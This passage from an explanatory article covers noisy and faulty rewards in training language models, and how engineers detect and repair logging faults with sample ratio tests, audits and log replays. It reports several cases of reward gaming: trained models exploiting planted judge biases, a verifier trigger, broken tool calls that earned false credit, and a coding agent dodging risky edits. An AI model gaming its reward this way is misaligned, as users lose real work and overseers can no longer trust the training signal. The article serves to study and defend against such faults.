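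Some exploits also take a while to appear. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge, a language model that grades answers. The trained models exploited only six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, so a run of 400 steps would have ended before the slowest exploit appeared.

### Forty per cent in one model, thirty in another

Studies of random errors seem to disagree about how much error a model can tolerate. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the reward for a random share of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%. With no questions reversed, it reached 75.85%.

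This is less surprising given that J, the factor by which random errors shrink the learning signal, is still positive, at 0.2. With 50% reversed, J is 0, and training failed. Lv and colleagues call this a collapse, and Gupta and Joshi describe it as a failure to learn.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% of questions reversed. J was 0.4 there, twice Qwen's value, so the error rate can't explain the difference. Lv and colleagues blame Llama's weaker reasoning ability. In a further test, they rewarded Qwen for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, and it still peaked at 70.21%. Much of Qwen's improvement seems to have come from bringing out abilities it already had. The gain in the phrase test did not last, because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until its answers hit the length limit.

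Qwen models can be misleading subjects for such tests. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One possible explanation is that the model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that methods using noisy or random rewards fail to transfer from Qwen2.5 to Llama or OLMo. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that rewards unrelated to correctness helped a Llama model on just two types of task. Memorised problems alone can't account for Lv and colleagues' result, since their model failed to learn when half the questions had reversed rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but improvement under a faulty reward is weak evidence that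 the fault is harmless.

The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group of answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP. When they reversed the test results for entire groups chosen at random, the average score stayed within 1 point of normal at error rates up to 20% and fell by 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites the paper for the claim that training tolerates error rates of up to 15%, but Plesner and colleagues write that their results do not establish a general threshold.

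At an error rate of 10%, reversing the results of single answers or single tests lowered the best score by 3.6 to 4.6 points. Reversing whole groups, or one test's results throughout a group, lowered it by less than 1 point. Most of these figures come from one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had expected errors in single answers to have very little effect.

A small calculation suggests why reward errors on single answers might matter more than errors that reverse a whole group. Suppose a model writes eight answers and all are correct. Reversing the rewards for the whole group gives eight equal rewards of 0, so no answer has an advantage and nothing changes. Reversing the reward for a single answer gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the model strongly away from correct work. If each reward has a 10% chance of error, at least one of the eight is wrong in 57% of all-correct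 groups. These pushes average out over time if the errors are random, but they add a lot of noise, and all-correct groups become more common as the model improves.

Plesner and colleagues also used language models as judges, whose errors depend on what the trained model writes. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 87.1%, compared with 90.0% with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each result comes from a single run. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the programs the smaller judge accepted were less often correct.

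The share of correct verdicts is therefore a poor guide to whether training will work. With 40% of rewards reversed, Lv and colleagues' verifier was right 60% of the time, and training still worked. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which judges with accuracy as high as 81% left a model worse than before training.

A review of 58 studies argues that most of the apparent conflicts among them disappear once the type of error and the training setup are taken into account. One study found noisy data "destructive", but its errors were wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes. These errors lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. Another study found that random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. That study trained models for a fixed time, penalised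 them for moving away from their starting point, and left out a common limit on the size of updates. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points.

Chance also affects whether a training run collapses. In a study of a judge that sometimes accepted empty answers, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into writing nothing.

The evidence for this explanation is strong only for a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks, even though many logged rewards come from such agents.

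### From verifiers to logs

The finding most likely to carry over from these experiments is that an error's structure matters more than its rate. A log that loses 20% of successes at random may only slow a learner down, while a much smaller fault can do more damage if it credits one easily repeated behaviour, especially one that replaces useful work. Conditional advantage applies directly to such a case, where true performance may stall if the falsely credited behaviour is usually helpful and may fall if it is usually unhelpful.

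False negatives in logs may still be harmful. The arithmetic models could avoid them without losing accuracy by giving the same number in another layout or language. The coding agent whose hour-long jobs often go unrecorded has no equally harmless way to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues make the related point that a model gets no signal to learn from when a verifier rejects every answer in some subject.

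Verifier experiments also leave out much of what happens in a production log. The verifiers return a verdict on every answer, so the experiments don't cover records that are lost before training. They don't cover duplicate or delayed rewards either, because each success can count only once and its reward arrives immediately. Most of the methods also compare several attempts at the same question, which is normally impossible when training on live requests.

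Gupta and Joshi describe no experiment that drops, duplicates or misdates events in a production-style log and then trains a model on it, and none has turned up elsewhere. Their search focused on verifiers, and they acknowledge that it may have missed work described in other terms. The experiments on answers cut off at the length limit come closest. A researcher could extend the arithmetic task by sending each result through a small logging system that loses long wrong answers more often than short ones, or records some correct answers twice.

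## Finding and repairing the faults

Many companies that train models on logs check the data automatically. A schema check tests the form of each record, for example whether the reward is 0 or 1 and whether every event has an identifier. A distribution check compares each new batch with earlier ones and flags jumps in statistics such as the average reward. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that such monitoring deserves more attention, because errors in the data can cancel out any gain from a better training algorithm.

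These checks work well for sudden breaks, but the example with methods A and B has none. B's false successes are well-formed records, and the average measured reward rises by 1.6 points over 220 updates, or about 0.007 points per update. Even with 10,000 sessions per update, chance alone typically moves the average by half a point, about 70 times as much. B's share of requests changes faster, but training is supposed to change what the policy does, so an alarm on that share would also go off whenever training worked. Comparing each batch with a fixed reference period would reveal the slow drift, unless the fault is older than the reference period and its effects already look normal.

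Engineers also have to decide what to do after an alarm. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* describes this problem at Meta, where models retrain frequently on new data that almost always contains some corrupted inputs. Checks that block retraining too often leave outdated models in use, while checks that block it too rarely let broken models reach users. Meta aims to stop retraining before a model's accuracy falls. A faulty reward can make measured performance improve, in which case there is no drop to warn engineers.

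Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They use the term "data cascades" for data problems that cause further damage downstream, and found that these were typically hard to see and slow to appear. For example, models for detecting eye disease had been trained on clean images and failed on images with small specks of dust. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project. The participants worked in fields such as health and road safety, and the researchers recruited some of them through personal contacts, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common faults are in click logs.

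### Counting the events that never arrived

The simplest way to detect lost events is to number them. In the sequence method that Gupchup and colleagues describe, the client adds 1 to a counter for each event and saves the counter on the device. Suppose the client creates events 1 to 10, and the server receives 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The gaps show that 4 and 8 are missing, so the server estimates a loss of two events out of eight, or 25%. The true loss is 40%, because events 1 and 10 are also missing but leave no gap. This underestimate shrinks as sequences get longer. The Skype team ignored very short sequences and needed at least two weeks of data for adequate coverage.

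The anchor method compares client events with a more reliable record. Skype's servers recorded every established call, so a call with no matching client event meant that the event had been lost. On more than a billion calls, the sequence method's estimate of loss was lower than the anchor method's by less than half a percentage point. The anchor method can't detect losses from calls that never reached the server.

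A learning system usually has a good anchor already, because the server records each decision before its outcome. But the client has to report failures as well as successes. A "closed without clicking" event, for example, would distinguish a reader who didn't click from one whose click was lost.

Sequence numbers reveal a loss only if the client numbered the event. A bug that prevents the client from creating an event for a failed task leaves no gap in the sequence. Neither method recovers what the missing events contained, but the counts help engineers reduce the loss. In one Skype test, raising an event's upload priority by one level cut its loss by 3.8 percentage points. In a laboratory test, shrinking events from 24 to 3 kilobytes cut the loss from 30% to 4%.

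### Rates for each action and each policy version

Gupchup and colleagues include event loss rates in the same report as an experiment's results. If an event's loss rate exceeds 5%, they mark every metric that depends on that event as invalid.

A learning system needs these rates measured separately for each action. Suppose again that the log loses 20% of B's failures, which is 8.6% of B's sessions, and nothing from A. While B handles 10% of requests, the overall loss is only 0.9%. It passes 5% when B handles 58% of requests, and by then training has already made B the main method. Measuring the loss by method would show 8.6% for B and 0% for A from the start. Splitting the duplicate rate by method would also reveal the duplicates in the example where 6% of B's successes arrived twice. Delays can be tracked by the share of each action's outcomes that arrive before the attribution window closes.

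If more log records go missing when a new policy goes live and the client software hasn't changed, the policy is probably choosing actions whose records get lost. If more go missing after a new client release under the same policy, the release is the more likely cause. When both change in the same week, engineers can separate the effects by keeping a small random group of users on the old policy.

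A language model's actions are harder to compare because it rarely writes the same answer twice. Engineers have to group answers by properties such as length, language, the tools used, or whether the answer ends with a question. They could also train a simple model to predict from an answer whether its outcome record will go missing. If its predictions are better than chance, whether a record goes missing depends on something in the answer. With either method, engineers could miss a trigger that nobody thought to include as a property.

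### Two identical arms

In an A/A test, both groups of users get the same version, so any difference between them should be due to chance. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022), a review of A/B testing, lists A/A tests among the checks an automated platform needs before people can trust it. At the usual 5% significance level, about one comparison in 20 should show a statistically significant difference. If one in five does, something is wrong with how the platform assigns users, records events or analyses them.

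An A/A test can't detect the false credit for method B. Both groups run the same policy and use B equally often, so the error raises both averages by the same amount.

SRM Checker's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that adding extra logging to only one group spoils an A/A test, because that group may recover more users. Engineers could use the same effect to test new logging code by giving both groups the same policy and installing the code in only one. Any difference in measured reward beyond chance would come from the code, though the test wouldn't show whether the old or the new number was right.

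### The sample ratio test

A sample ratio test checks whether the log contains the planned share of users in each group. Suppose a test with an even split has 100,000 users in its log, 50,600 in one group and 49,400 in the other. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from the expected 50,000, each divided by 50,000:

χ² = 600²/50,000 + 600²/50,000 = 7.2 + 7.2 = 14.4.

With two groups, the probability that chance alone would produce a value at least this large, called the p-value, is about 0.00015. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the company's platform withholds a test's results if the p-value is below 0.0005, so this test would fail. The ratio alone is not enough to judge by, because the same percentages among 1,000 users, 506 against 494, give a chi-square of only 0.144 and a p-value of 0.70.

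Microsoft found mismatches in about 6% of its tests, and LinkedIn used to find them in about 10% of tests that analysed only users who met some condition. According to SRM Checker, both companies had spent several years removing the causes, so other companies may well have higher rates. Logging faults are only one cause of mismatches. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019), which draws on tests of more than 25 products at four companies, compares a mismatch to a fever, which is a symptom of many illnesses.

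Missing users can reverse the result. MSN once increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. The sample ratio test failed, and the team found that a filter had removed some users as bots because they engaged so much with the new version. With those users restored, engagement had risen. SRM Checker gives another case, in which 2.48% of 9,463 users bought something with the old version and 2.51% of 7,681 with the new one. The new page took about five seconds longer to load, which affected the tracking. If the missing users had left without buying, the new version's apparent gain of 1% would become a loss of 18%.

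Companies that repeat the test every day get more false alarms, because each repetition is another chance for one. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, describe how eBay replaced the repeated test with one designed for continuous monitoring. It compares two hypotheses, that the true share is as planned (p₀) and that it is off by a tolerance δ, which is 1 percentage point for an even split. For a group whose observed share p̂ is too high, the test computes

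t = (2δ(p̂ − p₀) − δ²) / (2σ²), where σ² = p̂(1 − p̂)/n and n is the number of users,

and raises an alert when t exceeds log(1/0.05), or about 3. For 50,600 against 49,400, t is 4, so eBay's test would also raise an alert. With ten million users split 50.1% to 49.9%, chi-square is 40 and the standard test fails badly, but t is far below zero. Nie and colleagues consider such small gaps normal. If the gap did come from lost failures, it would raise a true success rate of 57% to only 57.2%.

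On 519 long-running experiments, the new test raised the share of correct alerts from 28% to 95%, while both the old and new methods caught about 48% of the labelled mismatches. But the labels counted any difference above 1% as a real mismatch, and the new test was built to ignore smaller ones, so part of the improvement comes from how the labels define a mismatch.

The test is harder to apply when a learner keeps changing the split. SRM Checker explains that the expected split then depends on the learner's strategy and on the data it has received so far. An analyst can calculate the expected split if the log stores the probability of each available action. Suppose the policy used B with a probability of 10% in 50,000 logged requests and 12% in another 50,000. The log should contain about 11,000 requests handled by B, give or take 99. If it contains 10,600, the shortfall is four times the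 expected variation, and B's records are probably going missing more often than A's.

### Equal counts with unequal records

A sample ratio test on users passes if every user appears in the log, even if some of their outcomes are missing. Suppose 50,000 users each make one request with A, another 50,000 each make one with B, and the app records the start of every session. If the log loses 20% of B's failures, B's recorded success rate is 62.4% instead of 57%, but the test still passes because the log contains 50,000 users for both A and B.

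*How to Measure Your App* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter check at Snap, which compares the share of users in each group who have any value for a given metric. In the example, all of A's users would have an outcome but only 91.4% of B's, so the check would fail. Snap applied it to 11 performance metrics in 61 experiments, and in more than 20% of them, most of the metrics failed. All 61 experiments had changed how often people used the app, so the rate is probably higher than usual. A real change in behaviour may also cause a failure, since someone who never opens the camera has no camera delay to record.

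This check misses faults that remove equal numbers of records from both groups. If the log loses 4,300 of B's failures and 4,300 of A's successes, each group has 45,700 recorded outcomes. A's recorded success rate is then 56.2% and B's is 62.4%, although A is better. The check also misses false values, because a failure logged as a success still counts as a recorded outcome.

### A small sample of true outcomes

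To find false values, someone has to establish what really happened. An auditor could call customers to ask whether their problem was solved, or an engineer could read a code change and run it. Either check gives a second observation of the outcome, which an ordinary learner lacks.

The audit can be small if it compares each sampled session with its log entry. Suppose 5% of B's sessions are failures that the log records as successes. A random sample of 59 of B's sessions then has a 95% chance of including at least one. An auditor who compared only average success rates would need roughly 770 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference, because the sample's success rate varies so much by chance.

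How the auditor draws the sample matters more than its size. The sample should come from the server's record of decisions, because the outcome log omits sessions whose outcomes never arrived. If that log loses B's failures, every record audited from it may be correct. The sample should also include enough sessions for each action. While B handles 10% of requests, a random sample of 200 sessions contains about 20 of B's, which leaves a 36% chance of missing the fault. Training can make a rare trigger common, as happened with "python", so the team has to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

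Audits also have errors. Customers who answer the phone may be more satisfied than those who don't, and an engineer may approve a change that later breaks something.

### Alternating with a trusted verifier

A team could also train on trusted outcomes some of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried this in arithmetic experiments, switching between the faulty verifier and a correct one. In runs that would otherwise have plateaued, models trained with the correct verifier for one step in ten learned more slowly but approached normal accuracy. In runs that would have collapsed, using it for one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, but using it for one step in two prevented it.

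In most cases, the models kept using the trigger, and the faulty verifier still ended up accepting almost every wrong answer. The models learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. Once every answer contains the trigger, the faulty verifier gives all of them the same reward, so training steps that use it have little effect and the correct verifier determines what the model learns.

A production team doesn't know beforehand whether a fault will cause a plateau or a collapse. Auditing enough outcomes for half of all updates would be impractical for a system like Composer, which learns from billions of tokens per cycle. The trusted verifier in the experiment was also a program that made no mistakes, unlike a human auditor. A small audit is probably better used to find the fault than to outweigh it during training.

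### Repairing the record

Once a check has failed, engineers need to know when the fault began and which records it affects. At eBay, they look at whether a mismatch started on a particular date, whether it is confined to certain countries or browsers, and whether other experiments changed on the same day. In one case, a test version slowed down the site in one country. Bots there became too slow for the filter to detect, so user counts also rose in other experiments in that country. SRM Checker suggests comparing the data at successive stages of the pipeline. If the counts match when events arrive but not after the join, the fault is probably in the join.

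Engineers can correct a fault if the stored events still contain the right information, for example by removing duplicates that share an identifier, moving the end of the day, or recomputing a metric under the old definition. They can't restore events that never arrived, so they may have to exclude the affected period. That period should include earlier decisions whose outcomes were due during the fault, as Google advises for lost conversions. The exclusion should cover all actions in the period, because removing only the records that look broken recreates the kind of filter that Composer learned to exploit.

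To correct past rewards, engineers replay the log by running the stored events through the repaired code. This requires the original events, the decisions with their probabilities, the old code and metric definitions, and the rewards that training used. The engineers should first replay the log with the old code. If it no longer reproduces the old rewards, something else has changed, such as a table updated since then, and they can't tell how much of any difference is due to the fault. An overwritten results file caused this kind of problem in Rajan's audit of coding tests. If the old rewards match, the engineers can run the repaired code and subtract its rewards from the old ones. The difference for each session is the error e, and its average for each action shows which behaviour the fault favoured. For methods A and B, the averages would be 0 and +5 points.

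A replay corrects the rewards but leaves the policy's past choices unchanged. If B handled 90% of requests during the fault, the log contains much less evidence about A than about B. Weighting by the logged probabilities corrects for this imbalance, but the estimate for A will be noisy. If the policy had stopped using A, a replay cannot show how A would have performed.

Repairs can also cause new problems. In 2020, a bug in a Microsoft product gave some users duplicate device identifiers. Developers fixed it and the users received new identifiers, but a few days later an A/B test on the product raised a sample ratio alert. Engineers therefore need to rerun their checks after a repair.

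### Undoing what the policy learned

Correcting a log changes future updates but not the model's current parameters. Under the simple training rule, B needs 146 updates to fall from 90% of requests back to 10%, which would take 30 days at one update every five hours. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the same fall takes about 890 updates, and recovery takes much longer the further the policy has moved. If B had reached 99.9% before anyone noticed, getting back down to 90% would take about 33,000 more updates.

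Some habits may never disappear, even after the log is corrected. If A and B were equally good and only the fault had made B dominant, the corrected log would give both the same reward, so training would not systematically reduce B. A coding model that learned to begin every answer with a pointless phrase could keep doing so for the same reason.

Rolling back to a saved version of the policy is faster. The version has to date from before the fault began, which may be months before anyone discovered it. Rolling back discards everything useful the policy has learned since then, though engineers can recover some of that by retraining the old version on the corrected log. They should then audit a sample of its decisions, because an earlier fault may have shaped the old version too.

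### What users would report

Jackson and colleagues claim that real users turn attempted exploits into bug reports, on the condition that the reward "truly captures what users want", so that a higher reward means a better model. A logging fault breaks that condition, so the claim then holds only if users notice the resulting behaviour and Cursor connects their complaints to the log.

Many of the faults described earlier would produce few useful complaints:

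| Behaviour that the fault rewards | What users would probably notice |
|---|---|
| Composer makes broken tool calls on hard tasks | The task fails, often with a visible error |
| A support agent tells customers to wait 48 hours | The problem remains, but the ticket already counts as resolved |
| Tab withholds good suggestions | Nothing, because the suggestions never appear |
| A news site favours clickbait over long reports | Weaker articles, but not the reports they might have seen |
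| An app sends notifications just before 4 p.m. | At most, a change in timing |
| An assistant uses method B instead of A | Slightly more failures, spread over many users |

Users are most likely to complain when they don't get what they asked for. They rarely complain about a better option they never saw, and no single user can see a small change in an average. As B goes from 10% to 90% of requests, true failures rise from 403 to 427 per 1,000. If one in 20 affected users complains, a company with 10,000 requests a week would see complaints rise from about 202 to 214 a week, an increase that ordinary variation could easily hide.

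Cursor's cases give the claim limited support. Composer's habit of asking questions instead of making risky edits must have been visible to users, but the engineers caught it through monitoring. The post doesn't explain how they discovered the broken tool calls. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. They think user feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. But it may be harder to trace a complaint about several hours of work to the step that went wrong.

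Complaints are most useful for finding logging faults if they arrive by a separate route, such as email, and support staff match them to the logged sessions. An angry message about a session logged as a success gives engineers a specific record to investigate, even if the number of complaints hasn't changed.
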